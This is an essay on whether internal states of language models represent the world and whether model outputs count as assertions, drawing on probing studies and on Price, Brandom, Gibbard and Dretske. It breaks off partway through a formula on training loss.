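# Representation in language models: tracking the world and asserting things about it

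## Language models, their internal states and the dispute over "representation"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text until it predicts well, rather than writing the rules for prediction themselves. To make a prediction, the program computes many intermediate numbers. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found patterns in these numbers that vary with things outside them, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the location of a city, or the truth of a sentence. Machine-learning researchers routinely call such patterns representations. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes one thing represent another, and they usually require more than this kind of correlation before they call something a representation. A second dispute is about whether a program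 that prints "Paris is the capital of France" has claimed anything.

Both disputes arise when a model gives a false answer while its internal numbers seem to indicate that the answer is false. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The model assigned a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo", and none of its 1,000 sampled answers was "Volvo Buses". The researchers had also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers, using other questions. They ran the model on the question with each candidate answer attached, and the classifier used the resulting numbers to estimate how likely that answer was to be correct. It gave "BMW" a score of 0.024 and "Volvo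 Buses" 0.465, the highest of the six candidates, with "Volvo" second.

Gekhman and colleagues take this as a fact that the model encodes but fails to express. That may be right, though two details make it less dramatic than it sounds. A score of 0.465 is below one half, so a classifier forced to sort answers into right and wrong would have rejected all six, even though it got their order right. And the model never reached the state that favoured "Volvo Buses" on its own, but only when the researchers supplied that answer.

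Similar cases go back at least to 2023, when *Cognitive Dissonance* described a model that favoured "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a classifier on its internal states favoured "no". What do such states represent, if anything? And did Gemma assert that BMW makes the bus when it printed "BMW"?

### What a language model computes

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic training task, next-token prediction. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>), and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the trained model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the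 text and runs again. The 0.761 for "BMW" is the product of these probabilities over the tokens of the answer.

Each token starts as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of Gemma's size. Each layer revises every token's list based on the surrounding tokens, so the list for "it" can come to depend on the noun "it" refers to. The list that one layer computes for one token is called an activation.

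An activation of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector v in that space, and an activation a gets a score along it by multiplying and adding:

v · a = v<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + v<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n</sub>

Much current research looks for directions along which the score varies systematically with some property of interest, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes them. The classifier in the Volvo case computes one such score and converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

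The model's final step also works with directions, which complicates the contrast between its internal states and its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. A classifier on the activations of layer 18, tested on forms of argument left out of its training, scored valid conclusions above invalid ones in about 96% of pairs. This resembles the Gemma result, but the final layer also yields a margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, which ranked valid above invalid in 89% of pairs. The model still always answered YES because every margin was above zero, the point where the answer switches. Moving that point by an amount fitted on other problems raised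 accuracy from 50% to 81%.

"The output" can mean the printed word, which here carried no information about validity, or the probabilities behind it, which carried most of what the classifier found. A claim that a model has information missing from its output depends heavily on which of the two is compared with the internal state. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier ranked answers better than both the probabilities and the model's own verdicts when asked to judge an answer, in all three models they tested.

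Training comes in two stages. Pre-training is next-token prediction on text from the internet, books and other sources, which produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns this into a chatbot, first with example conversations and then by favouring the kinds of response that people rank highly, for honesty and helpfulness among other things. The stages matter to the philosophy because pre-training rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true, while post-training can reward accuracy itself. The distinction can also help explain a model's behaviour. Villuri and colleagues found the lean towards YES in the base model too, which suggests that training a chatbot to be agreeable is not the only cause of the constant YES.

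### Vehicle, content and target

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, and its content, what it represents. A street map's vehicle is paper and ink, and its content is a layout of streets. The content determines what the city must be like for the map to be correct.

Machine-learning writing often uses "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a feature is sometimes a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity matters because questions about content and vehicles have to be answered separately. For example, we could learn that a model represents facts about cities, and not only facts about how people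 use city names, without learning whether its vehicles are single neurons or directions, and the reverse is also possible. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses "feature" only for content, so the claim that a direction tracks a feature could turn out to be false.

A third notion, the target, comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He imagines a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. To judge a line of play, it needs a description of the board as it would stand at the end of that line. By mistake, it describes a different possible position, one that is a stalemate, and so it rejects the line. The position that the description was supposed to describe on that occasion is its target, and the position it does describe is its content. In Cummins's words, "Error lives in the gap between target and content", and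 there can be a gap only if different things determine the two.

In a hand-written program, targets are easy to find. A variable called CURRENT_POSITION has that name because the program is designed to treat its value as the current position. Gemma has no variable that a programmer wrote to record whether an answer is correct. One could propose that the vehicle is the activation's score along the classifier's direction, its content is "this answer is correct" or "this answer is incorrect", and its target is whether the answer is correct. This proposal takes its content and target from the labels on which the researchers trained the classifier. The score might instead reflect how well an answer fits the wording of the question, or the model's confidence in the answer. Which of these it represents must depend on something about the model, either its training or its later processing.

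### The loose sense and the strict sense

In engineering, a representation is any internal encoding of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the study of what networks encode to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread across many units. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that a founding paper of deep learning defined the field as "representation learning". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the most permissive definition, under which an internal state r represents x whenever r depends statistically on x and the dependence is not spurious. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

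The rule is useful because it lets engineers compare the encodings in two networks without first settling a question in the philosophy of mind. But it is also very easy to satisfy. One standard measure of dependence is mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. This measure is symmetric, so if dependence were all that mattered, a city would represent any activation that represented it. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the theory of representation was turning into a theory of whatever is "causally relevant to the processing".

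The more serious problem is that the rule doesn't allow for representations that are wrong. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with glasses that flip the image entering the eye. Someone who puts them on reaches left for things on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Villuri and colleagues found a similar reversal in a language model. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, flipped. With one ordering of the options, it ranked valid conclusions below invalid ones in 97% of pairs. This margin is as informative as one that is right 97% of the time, since anyone who knew of the flip could read validity from it. Calling it wrong requires a standard for which way it should point, and no correlation provides that standard.

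In the strict sense, a representation must also have a standard of correctness, so that it can be mistaken. Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions: the state must reliably carry information about a feature, and the system's later processing must rely on that information. These conditions do not explain how a state could be mistaken. If a frog's neural state fires at flies and occasionally at bees, and the frog snaps at both, one could say the state means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Most such theories therefore appeal to function: the state is about what evolution, learning or design selected it to respond to. Millière and Buckner describe what an error would look like in a language model. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a classifier reads "plural" from the activation, and pushing the activation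 towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. Without a prior account of the state's function, the same experiment shows only that the state causes the verb.

Philosophers who want a strict sense of representation disagree about how strict it should be. Yetman offers four conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit it, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He does not require any link to success. For example, someone who always reads a map of Toronto upside down still has a map, even though they reliably get lost. As Mace and Roskies describe her position in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Frances Egan is more deflationary, holding that vehicles are real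 but taking a pragmatic view of content. On a view like hers, it may be a mistake to look for one fact about Gemma that settles what the score means.

### Three questions about one wrong answer

The evidence that a state in Gemma tracks a feature is a classifier that ranks answers well, and this evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was gathered. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. On new questions from the same dataset, the classifiers ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 80% to 97% of pairs. On a different dataset, they did so in only 39% to 66% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Training on several datasets together restored much of the performance. A classifier can evidently pick up something that goes with correctness on one kind of question but not on another.

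Does the model use the state as information about that feature? Using it in some other way is not enough. Yetman remarks that he could use his map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, but he would not be using it as a map. In the Volvo case, there is little evidence that the model uses the state as information. Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier's scores to choose among 1,000 sampled answers to each question, which raised average accuracy across their three models from 21.2% to 23.7%, but there the researchers were using the information. Only an intervention on the activations could show whether Gemma's own later layers rely on it.

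Tracking alone does not show that the model asserts anything on the basis of the state, because to assert a claim is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. A fuel gauge tracks the level in the tank without asserting anything. The philosopher Huw Price distinguishes representation as covariation with the environment from representation as a role in inference, and places assertion in the second category. Gemma's most likely answer was "BMW", but when the researchers gave it candidate answers to judge, it assigned a probability of 0.94 to "BMW" being true and 0.98 to "Volvo Buses". A person who endorsed both would have to withdraw one or explain how both could be true, but it is not obvious that Gemma is answerable in the same way. Even if "BMW" was an assertion, calling it a lie would require much more, starting with evidence that the state the classifier read helped produce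 the answer.

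## Two notions of representation: covariation with the environment and role in inference

A fuel gauge and the sentence "The tank is half full" both seem to represent the fuel in a tank. Huw Price thinks they do so in different senses, and that philosophers have created problems for themselves by looking for a single relation that covers both. The same problem arises within one language model, because it produces sentences and also has internal states that vary with features of the world, a little like gauges.

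### The matching game

In *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013), Price compares a common picture of language to a children's sticker book, in which the child places each sticker on the matching outline in a drawing of a scene. The stickers stand for all the statements we accept as true, and the drawing stands for the world. In this "matching game", each true statement should have a fact of the same shape, and the philosopher's job is to find it.

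The game works well enough for "The cat is on the mat". It gets harder with "Stealing is wrong" or "The coin has an even chance of landing heads" if the drawing contains only what science describes, because there seem to be more stickers than outlines. *Gibbard on Quasi‑realism and Global Expressivism* (Price, 2023) calls this a placement problem. One could argue that wrongness is a natural property after all, add outlines to the drawing, or throw the sticker away. Expressivists instead denied that "Stealing is wrong" was ever a sticker. On A. J. Ayer's 1936 version, it means roughly "Boo for stealing!" This gives the old division between descriptive claims, which belong in the game, and non-descriptive claims, which look like descriptions but do something else, such as express disapproval.

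Price's objection starts from minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to it. "It's true that stealing is wrong" just means that stealing is wrong. Many expressivists like minimalism because it lets them explain why people call moral claims true. But they can then no longer draw the old division, since minimalism leaves only one sense of "true", and moral claims are as true in that sense as any others. Minimalism can also explain why the matching game looked compelling. For any sentence we accept, we can produce a matching fact by repeating the sentence, as when we match "Snow is white" with the fact that snow is white. Because grammar guarantees the match, we can't learn anything from it about how the words are connected with snow.

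Price still thinks the expressivists noticed a real difference. In 1994 he distinguished minimal descriptions, which are any utterances that can be true or false in the minimal sense, from natural descriptions, which signal a condition in the speaker's physical surroundings. On this view, the expressivists' insight was that people mistake moral claims, which are only minimal descriptions, for natural ones. His later "new bifurcation thesis" instead distinguishes two senses of "representation". All declarative sentences represent in one sense, but only some also represent in the other.

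### Covariation and role

A state e-represents a condition if it varies with that condition or if its function is to do so. The "e" stands for "environment" or "external". Price's examples are the needle of a fuel gauge, the reading of a barometer, and states that evolved in animals to vary with something around them or, like thirst, with something inside the body. The appeal to function covers broken gauges, since a stuck needle no longer varies with the fuel but is still supposed to. It is much less obvious what a state in a trained network is supposed to do, and the answer depends on a theory of function.

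A token i-represents because of its position in a network of other items of the same general kind. The "i" stands for "internal" or "inferential". The token's position depends on what leads to it and what it leads to, and the definition doesn't mention any relation between the network and the world. "Internal" refers only to the links within the network. The word can mislead, because Price allows the network to be social, spread over the speakers of a language.

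Price also allows the network to be inferential, causal or merely computational, so i-representation covers a very wide range of cases. A variable like CURRENT_POSITION in Cummins's chess program, which one part of the program sets and other parts read, is a minimal case, and assertion is a rich one. The American philosopher Robert Brandom (2018) holds in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that the content of a claim is its role in reasoning, where it can both serve as a reason and need one. A person who makes a claim commits herself to it, and other people may ask what entitles her to it. Understanding her means knowing what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what it rules out.

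Any state of a program that affects another state has a role in the thin sense, so showing that a model's later layers respond to an activation establishes little about i-representation. It would be more interesting if the activation combined with others as in a good inference, so that states for "Lyon is in France" and "France is in Europe" together produced one for "Lyon is in Europe". Even then, nobody would have asserted anything or become answerable for it. An argument from "the model uses this state" to "the model claims this" skips most of the roles between affecting another state and making an assertion.

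Price finds a precedent in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished two notions of truth. The ordinary notion applies to mathematical and moral claims as much as to empirical ones. The other, which he called picturing, is a natural relation between linguistic items, taken as physical objects, and things in the environment. To understand the ordinary notion, Price asks what people do with the word "true" and why they would have such a word. Picturing is for scientists to investigate, and it needn't correspond to anything in everyday talk. Research on what a model's activations vary with is this second kind of investigation, but calling a direction in activation space a "truth direction" makes it sound like the first.

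### Two ways of going wrong

In both senses of "representation", something outside a representation can show it to be wrong, but the external constraint differs. If the needle sticks at one half while the tank drains, the gauge has failed to covary with the fuel level. We can discover this by comparing the needle with the tank, without appealing to reasons. A claim is wrong if it is false, and falsity is a fault under the norms of what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Those norms require a speaker who learns that her claim was false to take it back.

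Meeting that norm takes more than having good reasons. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, returns to a dispute with Richard Rorty, who saw no practical difference between aiming at truth and aiming at justification. If speakers aimed only to say what they had good reason to believe, two people with different evidence could say opposite things and both succeed, and neither would have reason to object. Their conversation would be what Price calls "a mere roll call of individual opinion". A norm of truth turns their difference into a disagreement, in which at least one of them is wrong even if both had good reasons for what they said.

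The two constraints are easy to confuse because one utterance can be subject to both, and "misrepresents" can describe a failure to meet either. Suppose someone looks at a white card under a red lamp and says "That's red". Her visual system is responding as it always does to red light, but her claim is false, and she should withdraw it when she notices the lamp. A driver who guesses that the tank is half full may be right, even though his guesses don't vary with the fuel. Price thinks philosophers have confused two old puzzles in this way. One is whether a frog's visual state tracks flies or small black objects. The other is whether "gavagai", a word that speakers of an imaginary language use when rabbits appear, denotes rabbits or undetached parts of rabbits. Both look like puzzles about indeterminate content. He assigns the frog to the study of covariation and "gavagai" to the interpretation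 of speech, and doesn't expect a solution to one to solve the other.

Sentences also covary with states of the people who utter them, and this covariation is easily mistaken for what the sentences say. In a 1999 lecture reprinted in the same essay, Price notes that speakers acquire a habit of saying "That's red" when their visual system is in a certain state, but they don't use the sentence to say that they are in that state. He has long called this the difference between saying when and saying that. Without this distinction, "Stealing is wrong" would report that the speaker disapproves of stealing, as Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit once argued against expressivists. By the same reasoning, every ordinary assertion would report the speaker's own belief.

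The same point applies to models. When Gemma printed "BMW" as the maker of the B58 bus, the word varied with the activations that produced it, very likely more closely than with anything about buses. It doesn't follow that "BMW" was a report on those activations. We can learn from the covariation when Gemma prints the word, but we need something else to determine what the word means there.

### A gauge, a moral claim, a laboratory report and a parrot

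A plain fuel gauge only e-represents the fuel level. The needle follows the level, and the driver draws the conclusions. In many cars, the reading from the tank also goes to a computer that estimates how far the car can travel. The reading then has a role in a small network of inferences, so it is an i-representation in the thinnest sense, but nobody would think that adding the computer makes the car assert things.

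"Stealing is wrong" is the reverse case. It has a full inferential role. Together with "Taking that bicycle would be stealing", it implies that taking the bicycle would be wrong; it rules out "Stealing is fine"; and anyone may ask the speaker to defend it. On an expressivist account, its function isn't to vary with moral facts in the environment, so it i-represents without e-representing. Someone who believes that wrongness is a natural property that people can detect will say the sentence does both. Price's distinction doesn't settle that dispute, but it allows the expressivist to call the claim true or false without conceding that it e-represents.

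Suppose a chemist dips litmus paper in a solution and reports "It's red". Michael Williams, whose account Price borrows, gives a rule for using "red" in such reports. The speaker must be reliably disposed, in suitable conditions, to call something red only when a red thing is in view. She normally needs no justification for the report, but others can challenge it in special circumstances, for example if the lighting is odd. The reliability requirement makes the report covary with the environment, while the provision for justification and challenge gives it a role in reasoning. The chemist can also infer from it that the solution is acidic. Her report is therefore both an e-representation and an i-representation. Scientific claims are Price's main example of sentences that are both.

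The last case comes from Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* (2000). Someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. With enough training, it might be as reliable as the chemist. But the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or implying "That's coloured", and it doesn't use the sentence as a reason for anything. In the terms of Brandom's lectures, it can label things but not describe them. The chemist could keep the parrot in her laboratory and conclude from its squawks that a solution was acidic, but the inference would be hers. If the parrot squawked at a green leaf, she could only treat it as a faulty instrument, because it would have made no claim for her to dispute.

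Training the parrot to be right 99% of the time instead of 80% would bring it no closer to making a claim. Similarly, raising the accuracy of a classifier trained on a model's activations can strengthen the case that the activations track something, but not the case that the model asserts it.

### Where a model's activation and its sentence belong

The score that the classifier read from Gemma's activations is most like the gauge. It varied with the correctness of answers on one set of questions, but may not on others. If Gemma's later layers rely on the score, it is like the reading in the car with the range computer and has at least a thin inferential role. If they don't, it is like a gauge that only the researchers look at. It lacks the rich role either way, because the model doesn't offer the score to anyone and nobody can ask what entitles the model to it. If developers trained a model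 to report such scores in words, people could challenge the reports, but the scores themselves would be the same as before.

An output sentence seems to be closer to the reverse of the parrot's case. The parrot responds reliably to red things but makes no inferences, while a model trained only on text has never encountered a red thing but has learned a great deal about which sentences go together. (A model that also takes images as input has something closer to the chemist's disposition.) *Do LLMs Speak?*, by Tanner Leighton (2025), applies Price's terms to model outputs and concludes that they clearly i-represent. When a model prints "The capital of France is Paris", users can infer that Paris is in France and reject the claim that Lyon is the capital, and the model adjusts its answer when a user corrects it.

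Part of this evidence concerns the sentence, not the model. "The capital of France is Paris" would support the same inferences if it appeared in an atlas, and "That's red" has its usual implications in English when a parrot squawks it. A speaker, unlike a parrot, can handle those implications. Leighton argues that models have this ability too, because training on text makes "Whales are warm-blooded" a probable continuation of "Whales are mammals". How far the ability extends has to be tested, and it varies from model to model. Gemma rated both "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" as very likely to be right about the bus, so on that question it failed to treat incompatible answers as incompatible. This is only one small model on one question, too little to generalise from, but it shows that models' handling of incompatible answers is worth testing.

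*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* goes further in Brandom's direction by proposing his inferential semantics as a foundation for understanding language models. Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa (2024) find that its refusal to start from representation, among other features, fits how these models are built and how they function. If they are right, the fit supports the half of Brandom's view on which meaning is a role in reasoning. The other half is that a speaker who makes a claim takes on a responsibility, and a network could make all the right transitions between sentences without doing that. Leighton concedes that although models are sensitive to the norms of language, in that they adjust and repair their output, they don't own commitments for which anyone could hold them accountable. Whether assertion requires such ownership is a question for theories of assertion.

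To address whether model outputs also e-represent, Leighton distinguishes two kinds of e-representation. Physical e-representation works by direct causal coupling, as in a thermometer. Symbolic e-representation works through people, as when somebody revises a map of Pittsburgh after the city builds a street. On his minimal account, a sentence is about the world in this second way when people are entitled to treat it as about the world, within a practice where anyone can challenge it and observations can force its withdrawal. He thinks model outputs might qualify, depending on whether one also requires such things as intentions or causal links.

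This is a reasonable account of how sentences are held to the facts, but the name doesn't fit. Challenge and withdrawal belong to the game of giving and asking for reasons, so what Leighton calls symbolic e-representation is largely Price's second constraint under the name of the first. The relabelling is a problem in the case of models because users can hold a printed sentence to the facts whether or not anything inside the model varies with those facts, so how people treat the output can't tell us about the activations.

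### Gibbard's case that denoting is tracking

Price distinguishes reference from tracking even for words like "red", where both are present. Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher best known for an expressivist theory of ethics, thinks they are the same relation when we talk about the natural world. His model case is someone looking at the pieces on a checkerboard. When things go well, her thinking corresponds to the layout of the pieces, and this correspondence gives her thinking its content. He thinks this model extends to good science but not to good ethics.

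His argument starts from a gap in minimalism. A minimalist can explain what it is for her own sentence "Snow is white" to be true, but to do the same for a French speaker's "La neige est blanche", she needs a relation between the French words and hers, which Gibbard calls co-reference. He says that "Londres" and "London" co-refer because both track London. He can't say this about "bon" and "good" because, as an expressivist, he doesn't think either word tracks anything. On his view, they co-refer because they play corresponding parts in expressing favour, so denoting is tracking for "London" but not for "good".

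Price replies that Gibbard's explanation for "good" also works for "London". Two words co-refer when the same rule governs their use. The rule for a word like "red" does mention tracking, since it requires a reliable disposition to respond to red things, but this is a causal condition inside the rule. If we replaced it with a requirement that the speaker reliably use "red" to denote red things, we would lose exactly the information that made the rule distinctive. Price also objects that if "expressing a state of mind" replaces "tracking" in Gibbard's argument, the same steps lead to the conclusion that "good" denotes the speaker's approval, which Gibbard rejects. Following Stephen Stich, Price warns that nobody has a settled theory of tracking, so it would be reckless to make reference depend on one.

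The reply shows that Gibbard doesn't need the identity to explain co-reference. It is less effective against the idea behind the identity, that tracking the same city is a large part of why "London" and "Londres" have the same rule. Price wants tracking to help explain particular vocabularies, and he allows that assertion may have begun as a tool for coordinating states that track the environment. But he refuses to say that reference consists in tracking.

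That step matters for language models. If Gibbard is right, evidence that the states behind a model's use of "London" track London in the right way is already evidence that its word denotes London. If Price is right, we also have to look at how the model uses the word. On both views, the model's word could denote London without the model having asserted anything, just as "London" on a luggage label denotes the city without being an assertion.

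### Should expressivism go global?

Price calls his general position global expressivism. Knowles (2026) describes it as explaining each way of talking by its function and history, without using representation as a theoretical quantity. That description is more accurate for truth and reference than for e-representation, which Price keeps. Simon Blackburn, who developed the modern form of expressivism about ethics, prefers a local expressivism. He gives expressivist accounts of morality, probability and causal necessity, and holds that other kinds of talk represent the world in a more substantial way.

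Price has two arguments that this halfway position is unstable. The external argument is that if minimalism is right, and notions like truth and reference explain nothing, Blackburn can't use them to say what is special about science. The internal argument starts from Blackburn's own explanation of why people put moral attitudes into sentences that they call true and false, which is that it helps them debate and coordinate. If this explanation succeeds, it should also work for ordinary beliefs, which are even more useful to coordinate, and that would leave nothing for representation to explain.

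In *Should expressivists go global?*, Matthew Simpson (2023) argues that both arguments fail. Against the external argument, he points out that one can be a minimalist about truth without being one about tracking. To say that "tree" tracks trees is to say that the presence of trees causes certain uses of the word, which already explains those uses. Price could reply that he meant only very general notions such as truth and reference, but then his conclusion would no longer conflict with Blackburn's view that tracking explains the use of some words and not others.

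Simpson thinks the internal argument rests on a confusion between explaining sentences and explaining thoughts. Perhaps we can explain why people say "Grass is green" just by citing their belief that grass is green and the benefits of voicing beliefs. But we would still have to explain the belief, and that may well require a relation between the concept of grass and grass. Pointing out that moral and scientific thoughts share features doesn't help Price either, because they might share them for different reasons. For example, a scientific thought might feel like a belief because of its subject matter, and a moral thought because of the kind of attitude it is.

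Simpson seems to have the stronger argument, at least on whether Blackburn's position is incoherent. This does little to undermine the distinction between e-representation and i-representation. Simpson remarks that Blackburn and Gibbard draw the same distinction in other words, and disagree with Price over which theories should be called "expressivist". Simpson's separation of sentences from thoughts is also useful for thinking about models. An account based on a model's training and the uses people have for certain sentences could fully explain why the model prints such a sentence, but leave the internal states behind it unexplained.

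A more basic challenge comes from philosophers who think inferential role can't fix content without tracking. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor held that reliable causal relations to the environment fix the content of mental states. The relation "north of" shows the appeal of this view. If A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C, but the same pattern holds for "taller than", "older than" and "heavier than". Someone who had only the pattern, with the words removed, couldn't tell which relation it concerned. Adding more inferences narrows the options, but it's hard to see how inferences alone could make "north of" refer to a compass direction.

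Inferentialists usually answer by counting more than inferences as part of a word's role. The rules Michael Williams describes include moves into language, such as looking at a compass and saying "That way is north", and moves out of it, such as walking north. Inferentialists who answer this way concede that using "north" requires tracking and deny only that tracking amounts to reference, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest.

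But a model trained only on text makes no such moves from a compass into language. It is linked to compass directions through people who had compasses and wrote things down. Leighton observes that a causal theorist who wants to extend the theory to public language must explain how causal grounding survives as content passes from perceivers to speakers to texts, and now to statistical training on texts. If it survives, a model's "north" might inherit its connection with north from the people who wrote its training texts, much as most people's word "quark" inherits its connection with quarks from physicists. If it doesn't, the model would need states of its own that vary with where places are, and not only with which place names appear near each other in print.

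## What reliable tracking requires

A state can vary with the location of a city closely or hardly at all, and philosophers disagree about how close the connection must be before one thing carries information about another. Fred Dretske set the strictest standard. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that p if

P(p | r, k) = 1 and P(p | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. The signal must make p certain, and p must not have been certain without it. If faulty wiring causes one ring in a thousand, a ring of the doorbell doesn't carry the information that someone is at the door.

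Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, characterises knowledge as belief that information produces. Nobody can know something false, so on this account a state can carry the information that p only if p is true. But then the state can't misinform anyone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that Dretske solves this by having a state represent whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can later occur when that thing is absent.

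Few states in a language model would meet Dretske's standard, even at the end of training. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. That is a very good result in engineering, but if the errors come from the activations and not from the probes, the activations don't meet Dretske's standard.

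Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of one, but didn't think the mistake was fatal to his general plan. An obvious alternative is to require only that the signal raise the probability of p, so that P(p | r) > P(p). Isaac (2018) offers a graded version, in which a signal's content is a list of log probability ratios. Each ratio compares how likely some state of the world is with the signal and without it. By these standards the faulty doorbell carries plenty of information, but so does almost everything else. It is therefore more useful to ask how much information a state carries, which depends on which cases we count.

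### Reliability depends on the population

Suppose a state is active for 90% of the prompts that contain a false statement and for 10% of those that don't, and that 5% of prompts contain one. Out of 1,000 prompts, 50 contain a false statement, and the state is active for 45 of them. It is also active for 95 of the other 950. When the state is active, the probability that the prompt contains a false statement is therefore only

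45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

If half the prompts contained false statements, the probability that a prompt contains one when the state is active would be 90%, with no change to the model. To reach 90% in the original population, the state would have to be active for about 0.5% of the prompts without a false statement, instead of 10%. On the probability-raising account, the state carries information even in the original population, because it raises the probability of a false statement from 5% to 32%. But if someone used it as an alarm there, about two in three alarms would be false.

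Some common measures don't reflect this. Villuri and colleagues, for example, reported how often their classifier ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one. This figure doesn't depend on how common valid conclusions are, so we can't use it to work out how often a high score would be right when valid conclusions are rare. The 90% and 10% in the example may also change from one population to another, just as the accuracy of Cho and colleagues' classifiers fell on a different set of questions.

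Even a perfect correlation within a population can be a coincidence. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses Dretske's example of Herman, whose children all happen to have measles. Dretske wanted information to rest on lawful connections, not coincidences like this one. A test set can contain coincidences too, for example if all of its false statements happen to mention a country. The claim "this state tracks falsity" is therefore incomplete without the range of conditions and the error rates, and there should also be some reason to expect the correlation to hold in untested cases.

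### Three relations called tracking

Researchers use "tracking" for three different relations, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Suppose we give a model a thousand city names and find a direction along which more northern cities score higher. This direction tracks latitude across items, because the city changes from case to case while each city's position stays fixed. A printed atlas tracks latitude in the same way, and it would still show the old position if a city moved.

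A state can also track a situation described in the prompt. As Othello-GPT processes more moves, its activations change with the position on the board. But they follow the list of moves, so if a spectator wrote down a move on the wrong square, the activations would match the spectator's notes rather than the physical game.

A fuel gauge can track the level of a single tank only because its input changes when the level does. Once its developers stop adjusting its weights, a text-only model has no input of its own that changes with the world. If Lyon elects a new mayor next year, the model's activations for "The mayor of Lyon is" will be the same as they are now.

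This limitation is easy to overlook because many of the facts that researchers test hardly change. A frozen model can stay reliable about the latitude of Lyon indefinitely. For facts that change more often, published error rates go out of date. If 2% of a country's towns change mayor each month, a model that named every mayor correctly at the end of training would name about 78% of them correctly a year later.

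### The information limit

There is a ceiling on what any activation can track. Call the activation A, the prompt T and the training corpus C, which here includes everything the developers used in post-training. The model computes A from T and its weights, and the weights depend on C and on random choices during training that have nothing to do with the world. If W is some feature of the world, then

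I(W; A) ≤ I(W; T, C),

where I is mutual information. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, by which processing a message can't add information about its source. (For a fixed fact such as the latitude of Lyon, W has to range over different cities, or over the places where Lyon might have been for all we knew beforehand.)

The right-hand side splits into two parts:

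I(W; T, C) = I(W; C) + I(W; T | C).

The first part is the information the corpus contains about W, and the second is the information about W that the prompt adds to the corpus. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin after training ends. The corpus contains no information about the result, so if the prompt doesn't mention the toss, the activations can't carry any either. If the prompt contains a report from a witness who is right 90% of the time, the activations can carry at most 0.53 of the one bit needed to determine the result, however large the model is.

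The ceiling can also be very high. In Othello, the list of moves fully determines the board, so Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, treats Othello-GPT as the most favourable case for recovering a hidden state from a text-like record. Ordinary text reveals a great deal about where cities are, because many of its writers had visited them or looked at maps. So the inequality allows a model trained on text to track more than the text itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the model tracks everything the text reveals. For example, a model might be given an encrypted document and its key and still fail to decrypt any of it.

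### Which distinctions training rewards

How much of the available information should we expect a model to keep? Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, answers this for an idealised predictor. The world is in one of finitely many states, and each state makes some next tokens more likely than others in a given context. An encoding sorts these states into groups, and the predictor has access only to the group. Training measures the predictor's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token on average. With the best possible use of the encoding, the loss is

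H(Y | X, W) + I(Y; W | X, E),

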